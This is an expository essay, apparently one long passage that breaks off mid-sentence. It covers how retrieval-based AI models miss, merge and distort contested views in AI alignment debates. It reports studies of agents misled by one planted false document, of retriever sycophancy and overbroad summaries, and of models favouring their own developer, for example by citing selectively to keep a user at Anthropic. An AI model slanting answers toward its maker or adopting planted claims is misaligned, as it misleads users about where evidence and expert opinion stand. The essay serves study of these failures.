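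Near-duplicates raise these figures. Researchers often post the same essay on their own blog and on one or two forums, other sites reprint it, and overlapping passages from a single document repeat some text. If five retrieved passages come from only two independent texts, the assistant has effectively made two picks, and the chance of missing the minority view rises to 0.8², or 64 percent. Duplicates can also change the proportions without adding any new arguments. If two of ten essays support the minority view and the other eight each appear on a second site, the minority share falls from 2 in 10 to 2 in 18, and five picks miss it about 55 percent of the time.

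Real searches rank passages instead of drawing them at random. This can be worse for a minority view, because a passage that ranks eleventh for a question will usually rank eleventh for everyone who asks it in the same words, and an assistant that reads only the top ten will miss it each time.

In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) measured how often this happens on contested questions. From debates and opinion surveys, they collected about 3,200 questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, each with a list of two or more perspectives. They ran several search models over Wikipedia, a snapshot of 134 million web documents, and pages from Google searches, all split into 100-word passages. A search succeeded only if its top five passages together covered every listed perspective.

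The best combinations, a large search model with either Google results or the web snapshot, did so for 35 and 40 percent of questions respectively. With Wikipedia, the same model did so for 18 percent. About two thirds of its passages from the web snapshot were on topic, expressing at least one of the listed perspectives. When a search found only one side of a two-sided question, it was more often the yes side.

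To find out whether the documents or the ranking caused the failures, Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from each search model except the largest. The pools covered every perspective for 89 percent of questions on the web snapshot and 81 percent on Google results, but only 63 percent on Wikipedia. This suggests that the web collection usually contained the missing perspectives, but the search ranked them too low.

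The 89 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. A language model judged whether each passage contained a perspective, and its accuracy against human labels implies that about a third of the passages it marked as containing one did not. In a pool of several hundred passages, a few such mistakes could make a perspective look covered when it isn't. Still, the gap between 40 and 89 percent is large enough that ranking very likely accounts for much of the loss.

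### How the wording of a question steers the search

The person asking can also tilt the results without meaning to. Chen and Choi replaced each neutral question with a statement of one side, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", and searched with that instead. They measured the tilt as (p − n)/p, where p is the share of retrieved passages supporting the positive side and n is the share opposing it. If 40 percent support it and 20 percent oppose it, the tilt is 0.5. Searching with the supporting statement raised the tilt for every search model, and searching with the opposing statement lowered it. They call this "retriever sycophancy". It happens because a passage arguing that something will fail tends to resemble a query that assumes it will.

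Vykopal and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they varied the wording so that the user either wanted to check a claim or believed it and wanted confirmation. GPT-4o cited non-credible sources 1.8 percent of the time for users checking a claim and 2.7 percent for users who believed it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Perplexity's share of credible sources did not change.

The two results are compatible, because one concerns which side a passage takes and the other how reliable its publisher is. A biased question could retrieve five one-sided passages from reliable publishers. Chen and Choi gave the statements directly to the search models, whereas full assistants often rewrite a question before searching, which may remove some of the bias. For alignment, Chen and Choi's result is a reason to expect that "Why will training on human ratings fail?" and "How can training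 on human ratings keep working?" will retrieve different parts of the literature, so each user could conclude that the literature agrees with them.

### Ways to find the missing positions

The oldest remedy is to penalize repetition. Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, picks passages one at a time. It gives each remaining candidate the score

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest passage already picked)

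and takes the highest. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against novelty. This works well against near-duplicates, since a reposted essay is almost identical to one that the software has already picked.

Maximal marginal relevance works less well for finding opposing views. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and the first pick argues that a training method will fail. One candidate argues in nearly the same words that the method will not fail. Its similarity is 0.80 to the question and 0.92 to the first pick, so it scores 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06. Another candidate agrees that the method will fail, but argues from the history of financial regulation. Its similarities are 0.75 and 0.60, so it scores 0.375 − 0.30 = 0.075. The assistant selects this second candidate and ends up with two very different passages on the same side.

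The measured gains are correspondingly modest. Chen and Choi tried this method in eight combinations of search model and collection. Coverage rose in four, and the share of on-topic passages fell in all eight. In the method's best case on the web snapshot, the share of questions with complete coverage rose from 30.6 to 33.6 percent.

A more direct approach is to train the ranking on viewpoints. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (2026) describes a simple ranking model that predicts how much viewpoint coverage each passage would add to those already chosen. In one example, maximal marginal relevance finds three of four viewpoints and the new model finds all four. On the paper's four benchmarks, the best possible choice from the same candidate passages would have covered more viewpoints, so there is room for improvement. Training such a model requires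 examples in which somebody has already identified the viewpoints, and for alignment that would mean deciding which positions count.

Another option is to run a separate search for each position. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several perspectives on a question without seeing the reference list, searched with each one, and took the top results from each search in turn. Coverage rose in six of the eight combinations. The largest gain was again about three percentage points, from 21.6 to 25.0 percent, and in one combination coverage fell by almost half. *DIVERGE* (2026) uses a similar method, but first turns a proposed answer into a question it could reasonably answer, then searches with that question. For example, the view that AI systems can help people check difficult work might become "How can people supervise work they cannot judge unaided?" Searching with that question could find research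 on scalable oversight that a search for "will alignment fail?" would miss.

*Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) applies the same idea inside the search model, using several query vectors for one question because good answers may lie far apart. *Search for Coverage* (2026) trains the search model to find passages that answer different sub-questions. All these methods depend on something or someone supplying the right divisions. If the model that writes the perspectives lists only optimism and pessimism, it won't search for the view that it is too early to tell.

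The easiest remedy is to search deliberately for the opposing case. Chen and Choi's sycophancy test is indirect evidence that this would help, since searching with the opposing statement brought back more opposing passages. An assistant can therefore use the tendency that misleads a user with a one-sided question to find what that user would have missed. This works better for two-sided disputes than for most alignment disputes, where the alternatives to "it will fail" include "it will work with help" and "it depends on how fast AI advances". The search will also find opposition to almost anything, including well-established findings, so the assistant still has to judge how much support the opposing views have.

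Improving the search cannot help an assistant find documents that nobody has added to its collection. Judging by Chen and Choi's pools, missing documents matter less than ranking does on the open web, but they may matter more in a collection the size of Stampy's. StampyAI lets anyone suggest a document, so critics of the field, or readers who know their work, could fill some of the gaps.

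## How conflicting sources are merged into a single verdict

When a search finds both sides of a dispute, the model has to write one answer from passages that contradict each other. Whether it should report the disagreement or resolve it depends on why the passages disagree. If two pages give different figures because one is out of date, the reader wants the newer figure rather than an account of a controversy.

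### Five kinds of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted the possibilities into five types and defined how an assistant should respond to each.

| Type | How the sources relate | Expected answer | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | They agree, perhaps in more or less detail | State the answer plainly, without adding doubt | Who gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026? Every source names Paul Christiano. |
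| Complementary information | Their answers differ, but one person could accept them all | Combine them, without presenting a debate | How high did AI researchers put the risk in the 2023 survey? One source gives the median of 5 percent, another the mean of 16.2 percent. |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Their answers are incompatible and the matter is contested | Report the debate and summarize each side neutrally | Will training on human ratings keep much more capable systems under control? |
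| Outdated information | Their answers are incompatible because the facts have changed | Give the current answer, with or without the old one | Is Google DeepMind's interpretability team trying to reverse-engineer neural networks fully? It was, until it changed its priorities in 2025. |
| Misinformation | At least one of them is wrong or misleading | Disregard it and answer from reliable sources | Did Christiano predict that AI will probably kill most of us? An article's subtitle has him predicting it, but none of his quoted remarks does. |

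The hardest distinction is between complementary information and conflicting opinions. Sources are complementary if one person could plausibly agree with all of them, but short excerpts can give the wrong impression. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets on Google's results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events in the company's history. An assistant that read only the snippets might have reported a dispute among historians.

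Alignment questions can also involve several types of conflict at once. An assistant describing Geoffrey Hinton's current view of the risk should use his September 2026 estimate, not the one he gave in 2024. But his newer estimate does not replace the much lower one that superforecasters gave in 2022, because they are different people who disagree with him. An assistant that always preferred the newest source would leave out the superforecasters' estimate just because it is older.

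### How often a model responds as expected

To test how models handle these types, Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS from 458 search queries, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labeled each query independently and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5.

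Several models then answered the queries from the search results, with citations. A plain prompt simply asked for a good, concise answer. A two-step version had the model name the type of conflict before answering, and another gave it the annotators' label. A model judge decided whether each answer followed the expected behavior, and agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 test cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the mode that reasons before answering, followed it this often:

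| Type | Plain prompt | Model names the type first | Model is given the true type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the plain prompt, the model handled just over a third of the contested questions as expected, although the search results supported 96.2 percent of its factual sentences across the whole benchmark. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of its failed answers and found that, on contested questions, it either gave a single viewpoint or gave several but strongly favored one. In one of their examples, a model was asked where the hot dog originated and described only the Chicago-style hot dog. A better answer mentioned that Frankfurt and Vienna both claim the original sausage.

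Naming the type first doubled the success rate on contested questions without any new documents or training, so the model could evidently already write more balanced answers than the plain prompt produced. The score fell slightly where the sources agreed, typically because the answer hedged needlessly, which is a mild form of false balance. The two-step prompt fixed about 43 contested answers and spoiled about 6 undisputed ones. But the share of contested questions is probably far higher in the benchmark than in ordinary search traffic. At the same rates, the two-step prompt would spoil more answers than it fixed if undisputed questions outnumbered contested ones by more than about ten to one.

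These models are now old, and a partial rerun from October 2026 casts doubt on the exact figures. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the same plain prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time without the reasoning mode. Its model judge passed 82.4 percent of the answers to contested questions, and 97.1 percent when the model was given the true type. Across all types, the same model without reasoning scored 65.7 percent in the original study and 87.9 percent in the rerun. Much of that gap probably comes from a more lenient judge, although Google may also have changed the model.

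Neither study's judge saw the search results, so it was unlikely to notice when an answer left out a viewpoint without hinting that it existed. In the rerun, the judge's agreement with people is also weak evidence that its verdicts are reliable. It matched the human verdict on 92 of 100 answers, but about 90 of the 100 were acceptable, so a judge that passed every answer would have done almost as well.

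Giving the model the true type helped under every judge. Having a model work out the type itself is less certain to help, since the benefit disappeared when Khatri and colleagues used a second judge. Models also still often get the type wrong. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash named it correctly for 70.0 percent of queries. Shuffling the search results changed its label for 9.4 percent of queries, compared with 3.4 percent when it ran again on the same input.

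Removing the publication dates did not measurably change accuracy. The models seem to recognize outdated pages from their content, including wording such as "former" or "as of". This is a problem for disputes among researchers, because an essay whose author has since changed her mind still reads as if she holds the view.

The vectors used for search don't help much in detecting conflicts either. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 5,000 simple facts with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. Vectors from a small embedding model did not separate the three types, and those from a larger model separated them only vaguely. Adding one simple trained step separated them clearly, so software can learn to detect flat contradictions, but opposing essays on alignment seldom contradict each other so directly.

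### Which source the model follows

If a model does pick a side, it does not necessarily favor the better-supported source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a contested yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web passage for each answer. Across many such pairs, they counted how often the model's answer matched each passage. Models agreed more often with passages that were more relevant to the question. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question made models agree with a passage substantially more often. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone made no difference or slightly reduced agreement.

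The models tested were from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so current ones may weigh evidence better. If the tendency persists, a forum post titled "Will alignment training fail?" could influence an assistant's verdict more than a careful paper that answers the same question under a technical title.

The number of documents supporting each answer also affects the verdict. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built 500 ambiguous questions with up to three valid answers each, and varied how many documents supported each answer. For example, Michael Jordan's birth date depends on whether the question means the basketball player or the professor. Standard methods did worse as the support became more uneven. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having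 the copies debate before another copy combined their answers. Reposted essays could therefore distort an answer about alignment even when the search has found every position.

Deep research agents can in principle check a suspicious claim by searching further. The benchmark *DRNOISE* (July 2026) tests whether they do. Each of its 100 tasks has a single correct answer that no document states outright. The agent must piece it together from records such as invoices and shipping logs, and two separate sets of records lead to it. Each task also has a second version, which adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

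That one document lowered the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7 to 15.7 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7 to 1.0 percent. The models mostly switched to the wrong answer in the added document. In a closer analysis of GPT-5.4, every run retrieved at least one of the true records as well as the false document, but the agent stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

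Further tests on GPT-5.4 showed what helped:

- A general instruction to verify the evidence raised accuracy from 12 to 28 percent. More specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67 percent, but they were written with this trap in mind.
- Presenting the false claim as a hedged, anonymous forum post reduced how often the agent adopted it, from 84 to 54 percent of the tasks it had previously solved. An official audit report was about as persuasive as the original trade publication.
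- With all the records placed directly in front of it, along with the false document, the model answered 91 percent of the tasks correctly.

The last result suggests that GPT-5.4 could usually work out the truth when it had all the evidence, but often stopped before collecting all of it. The benchmark makes this mistake unusually likely because it never states the right answer directly. When the experimenters replaced one set of records with a document that stated the answer, accuracy rose to 63 percent.

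A headline about Christiano's forecasts could have a similar effect, since an agent that accepts it may never reach the passages that correct it.

### How summaries lose hedges and scope

A model can also misrepresent a dispute without choosing a side, by broadening each source's claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about particular people into claims about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned findings into recommendations.

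One trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary omitted the doses, the period and the comparison, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

On 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o made a broader claim than the abstract did in 48 percent of its summaries, Llama 3.3 in 71 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14 percent. Most models did this more often when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's rate rose to 61 percent and DeepSeek's rose from 29 to 67 percent, although Claude's fell to 8 percent. For full medical articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a generalized conclusion were almost five times the odds for a summary that experts wrote for other doctors.

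Some of the changes counted are minor. One summary changed "was associated with" to "is associated with", which many readers would accept. The ten models are also old, and there is less evidence about newer ones. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions worded in different ways. Laypeople rated unqualified claims, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. This suggests that newer models still treat a broad claim as a strong one, though the study did not measure how they write summaries.

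Some hedges are already missing from the sources an assistant reads. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine learning abstracts from before and after the spread of language models, and finds that words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent rarer. Researchers' use of language models to write abstracts is a plausible cause, though the comparison cannot prove it.

Omitting the scope of findings can even create a conflict between them. Suppose one experiment finds that AI assistance helped graders catch planted errors in short programs, and another finds that it did not help them judge long essays. These results are complementary, because both can be true. But if the assistant shortens them to "AI assistance helps people supervise AI" and "AI assistance does not help people supervise AI", they contradict each other. The assistant then has to either report a debate that the two teams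 never had or declare one of them wrong.

### What thousands of papers can reveal about a debate

An assistant that answers from ten passages uses only a small part of a large literature. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, instead tried to map the entire dispute over what causes high-temperature superconductivity. These superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory cannot explain, and physicists have argued about the cause since the 1980s.

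The team found about 180,000 papers on superconductivity published from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms. A language model then scored each paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each mechanism. About 5,400 papers supported at least one mechanism, and those papers supported 1.79 on average.

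The map made sense to specialists. The older explanation, based on vibrations in the crystal, dominated until new materials appeared in the late 1980s, after which support spread over several rival explanations. Support also differed between families of materials, so the field has no single answer to what causes high-temperature superconductivity. In a check on 50 papers, rewording the instructions changed the overall pattern of scores little, and using a different model changed it somewhat more. A similar map of alignment research could show which positions exist, when each appeared and what evidence its supporters use, which is more than a short answer usually provides.

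Stable scores are not necessarily correct, however. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate what a paper found from how its authors interpreted it. It also cannot distinguish citations that support a paper from those that criticize it or merely give background. So many of the papers study one family of materials, the cuprates, that the mechanisms favored for cuprates would dominate a simple total.

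They also tried weighting the papers. A paper's adjusted score was proportional to

score × number of citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique in years)

where the average runs over the techniques that the paper used. Under this formula, a paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100. A technique introduced 20 years after another counts e^(0.05 × 20), or about 2.7 times, as much. The weights changed the apparent state of the debate, for example by raising support for one group of explanations of the cuprates. Other weights would have given yet another picture, and nothing in the literature itself determines which is right. The team adds that full agreement is hard to reach even among its own members.

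*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same field, tested individual answers. Twelve experts wrote 67 questions and graded the answers of six assistants without knowing which was which. One criterion was whether an answer gave several perspectives where physicists disagree. The two assistants that used a selected collection of 1,726 experimental papers did better overall than the four that relied on their training and web search. They still missed a lot. For one question, the experts expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. The assistants were from 2024, so the comparison between types of source is more useful now than their scores.

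### Why counting papers does not measure agreement

Counting papers as votes for or against a position can misrepresent how many researchers hold it, because researchers on one side may write more papers than those on the other. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers think a training method will fail and write four papers each, while the other 70 think it will work and write one each. Then 120 of the 190 papers, or 63 percent, predict failure, although 70 percent of the researchers expect success.

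This kind of imbalance is likely in alignment, because machine learning researchers who find the worry implausible will usually publish nothing on the question. Papers also remain in the count after their authors have changed their minds, and a paper that explores a position may not endorse it.

A count of experimental results also doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Suppose a method works, but its effect is so small that each experiment has only a 30 percent chance of detecting it. The probability that a majority of ten experiments detect the effect is about 5 percent. With fifty experiments, it drops to about 0.1 percent, so gathering more studies makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. Combining the sizes of the measured effects would avoid this problem, but most alignment arguments are not experiments and have no effect sizes to combine.

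An assistant usually has only a few passages to count. If a literature were evenly divided and the search picked ten passages from it at random, at least seven would fall on the same side about 34 percent of the time. The assistant could then write that most sources agree, which would be true of the ten passages it had read but not of the literature.

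## What the model adds from memory and from its maker

A language model learns a great deal about AI alignment from its training data before it receives any retrieved passages. Engineers call this its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. Memory can override a retrieved passage, affect which passages the model relies on, or fill a gap left by the search. The company that trained the model may have influenced what it learned, and several of these companies take sides in the disputes that users ask about.

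### When a document contradicts memory

Studies seem to disagree about whether models follow a document or their memory when the two conflict. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47 percent of the time when a document contradicted it. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted the document's answer about 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to the kind of document each study used. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the remaining details no longer fitted. Xie's team used fluent text written to support the new answer.

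Jeripity Venkata also tested how much the situation matters, using 450 simple facts, such as who directed a film. Each came with one invented sentence giving a different answer. In one condition, the model saw this sentence together with the question. In another, it had already answered from memory before the sentence arrived as a new source that disagreed. A smaller test on 100 facts warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge. The models adopted the invented answer this often:

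| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

A retrieval assistant usually works in conditions like those in the first column, because its job is to answer from what it finds. This helps when people in a dispute change their minds. If the model learned in training that a researcher was optimistic, but the search finds her recent retraction, the assistant will probably report the retraction. It will probably also repeat an error that a source states confidently, as the agents in the DRNOISE benchmark did after reading one false document.

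Claude was less likely to change its answer when the fact was well known. After answering from memory, it switched to the invented answer for 95 percent of the most obscure facts but only 72 percent of the most famous ones. An outdated account of Geoffrey Hinton's views, which many web pages repeat, may therefore be harder to correct than one of a little-known researcher's views, especially late in a conversation.

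These experiments used a single document and facts with one right answer. Searches on alignment questions usually return several passages that contradict each other. Earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that models then tend to prefer the passage that agrees with their memory.

### How memory selects and fills in

Reading can change the position a model states on questions of opinion. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to support or oppose positions on 51 political questions, such as gun control, before and after a reading task. The models changed 7 to 27 percent of their answers after reading assigned conservative or progressive texts of up to 80,000 words, but only 2 to 11 percent after doing their own web research. GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent of its answers after the assigned reading and 1.7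 percent after its own research.

Web research may have moved the models less than a single partisan book did because the text it returned was more balanced. The models may also have searched for, and paid more attention to, material that fitted their starting positions. The overall figures can't separate these explanations. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models' stances on political questions flipped when the prompt contained arguments against those stances. Opposing arguments can therefore change a model's answer if they reach it, so it is important to know what keeps them out.

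The order in which an agent searches could make its account of a debate less faithful. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), an analysis of 4,800 agent runs, describes how an early document that supports one conclusion can lead the agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds counterevidence. The agent writes its first query before it has read anything, so the model's memory could start this process by shaping that query.

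Models also have learned preferences among sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models and found that several consistently favored information attributed to particular publishers, journals or platforms. This preference could outweigh the content, and it persisted despite prompts to avoid it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measured the effect in complete searches, for decisions such as which product to buy or which paper to cite. When an item from a preferred source met one requirement fewer than an item from a source they tended to avoid, agents still chose it about two thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when the sources were reversed.

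Much of the alignment debate takes place on forums and personal blogs. If models have learned to prefer journals or large laboratories, they could discard a position from a forum or blog even after the search has found it. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, hiding the source weakened the preference, so software could hide names while the model selects passages. The software would have to restore the names before the model writes, so that the model can attribute each view.

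When no passage contains a position, the model may supply it from memory, which improves coverage but weakens support. A strict instruction can prevent this. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer only from the document, all of them gave the document's answer every time. But in a dispute, the same instruction would also exclude any position that the search had missed. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that relying blindly on documents and trusting only memory can both do harm. It adds that a model judge's own knowledge may bias its grading. The judge might pass a sentence that matches what it learned in training, even if the cited source doesn't support it.

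### What 241 models say about extinction

In November 2026, Kauk tested how 241 language models from 33 developers answer a question about AI risk from memory, without web access. Kauk used the exact wording of the general question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI authors, and asked each model for a best estimate, a 90 percent interval around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, then compared the averages at the default settings with the surveyed researchers' answers.

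| | 241 models | 1,321 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Averaging explains a little of this contrast, because it smooths out variation between a model's runs, while each researcher answered only once. Judging by how consistent the models were from run to run, their single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

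Newer models agree even more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. Newer models did not give higher estimates, but more expensive ones did. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2 percent for those priced at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the intervals.

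The models also largely agreed on the cause, choosing loss of control over AI in 88 percent of answers and competitive pressure in another 10 percent. They had to assume that the catastrophe had happened and pick one of four causes, so these answers don't show how much concern they would express about loss of control in general.

Words such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters" appeared in 18 percent of the explanations. Kauk thinks the estimates are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by alignment training. He warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

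The spread between models in the experiment shows how much they differ from one another, but the experiment doesn't establish that a model would misreport what researchers think. Suppose every model had memorized all 1,321 survey answers and gave their mean as its best estimate. All 241 models would give 16.2 percent, yet any of them could still report that most researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. To know whether an assistant represents the experts faithfully, we need to check how it describes the spread of the experts' answers.

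A model misrepresents expert opinion if a user asks what AI researchers think and it replies "about 10 percent" without mentioning how widely they disagree. Kauk's prompt didn't include a question about researchers' views, and a model that gives the same answer when asked for its own estimate doesn't misrepresent them.

His results do give users a reason not to treat several assistants as independent sources. Someone who gets answers of 9, 10 and 11 percent from three assistants may think they confirm each other, but all three may be repeating the same few surveys and essays.

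A direct test would ask the models for the median of the survey respondents' answers and the range containing the middle 90 percent. Each model would answer once from memory and once with the survey paper among its retrieved passages. If the range was too narrow only when the model answered from memory, retrieval would fix the problem. If it was still too narrow with the paper retrieved, memory would probably be interfering with the model's use of the evidence.

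The experimenters should also ask an open question, such as "How likely do AI researchers think human extinction from AI is?" Users are more likely to ask this than to request percentiles, and the answers would show whether the models include the disagreement without being prompted. Comparing each model's own estimate with the one it attributes to researchers would show whether models that give higher estimates also attribute higher estimates to researchers. Using a new survey that could not have been in any model's training data would separate reading from recall.

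### When the maker is a party to the dispute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make assistants and also employ many of the researchers who argue about training methods and interpretability. The conclusions that the public and governments reach in these debates could affect what the companies are allowed to sell, so it matters whether the models favor the companies that made them.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested this by giving 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models made by those companies. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. The stories ranged from a customer's month-long wait for Anthropic to fix a billing problem to OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. The 25 prompts included requests to summarize a story, judge its author's fairness or say how it reflected on the chief executive.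 All but one prompt supplied the full article. Model judges then scored how favorable each response was to the company.

The resulting measure, partiality, is how much more favorably a company's models discuss its own bad news than that of other companies, after adjusting for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges. Zero means no favoritism, and 1 would mean the models were always entirely favorable about their own company and entirely unfavorable about the others.

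| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's figure corresponds to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.14. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable models were the least partial. DeepSeek's figure, for instance, fell from 0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro. Newer models may have less of this bias or be better at recognizing a test. Two Claude models sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and advised some skepticism, which no other model did. But the Claude models appeared to question whether a story was real in 22 percent of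 responses about Anthropic, compared with 9 percent of those about other companies.

The experiment can't show why the bias exists. Finke and Casper suggest that developers may have trained for it on purpose or caused it by accident, or that models may have learned on their own to protect their maker's reputation. The experiment does show that giving a model the source text doesn't guarantee an impartial account of it. Because the experimenters chose the articles, we don't know whether an assistant would avoid retrieving or citing such material. We also can't infer from results on stories about lawsuits and billing problems that Claude would overstate Anthropic's progress in interpretability.

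*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that comes closer to an alignment question. The researchers showed models a post in which Gary Marcus, a critic of the field's reliance on language models, argues that such models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. They added a tag or mention of one of six AI companies and asked how likely any company was to reach AGI through language models by 2035. The choice of company should make no difference, because the question is about all companies.

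They also asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, after the user mentioned considering investing in one of the companies. Each model gave 1,000 answers for each company and each of three wordings. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate moved when the prompt named the model's own maker rather than another company.

| Model | AGI through language models | Range across the three wordings | AI bubble bursts |
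|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +3.2 | +1.4 to +6.0 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.8 | +1.3 to +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 to +2.4 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to +1.0 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 to +0.3 | about 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.9 | −9.7 to +0.4 | +1.2 |

A higher AGI estimate and a lower bubble estimate both favor the company. The Claude models therefore leaned toward Anthropic, the GPT models showed no consistent bias, and Gemini leaned against Google. Gemini's result on the AGI question came mainly from one wording of the question. The bubble question is weaker evidence, because a model could reasonably read it as partly about the company the user wanted to invest in. The conflict of interest was mostly absent from the Claude models' summarized reasoning on the AGI question.

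Betley and colleagues also found signs of selective citation, which is even more relevant to retrieval assistants. They tested a user who had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a better-paid but duller one at another, and who asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which makes the duller job look less risky. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. Fable did mention a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of its answers about Anthropic offers.

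Even if every one of those citations were accurate, the selection would still depend on the company's name. But the model cited from memory, and a search might reduce the effect. The researchers also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse relative to its competitors. A null result is ambiguous too, because a model may have no preference for its maker or may have one and keep it out of its answers.

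It isn't obvious which answers to alignment questions would serve a model's maker. A company that sells itself on safety might benefit if people believe that AI is dangerous, that the company's own methods work, or both. A higher estimate for AGI could make a company's technology look more impressive and also strengthen the case for regulating it. To test for bias toward the maker, researchers would first need to state which answers count as favorable.

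### A preference for AI itself

Models may also favor AI as a field, whichever company made them. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested eleven models without web access, asking for the five best investments, subjects to study, careers or startup ideas. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. Because nobody knows how often AI should appear, bias is only one possible cause of its prominence.

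Their other experiments compared the models' estimates with official records:

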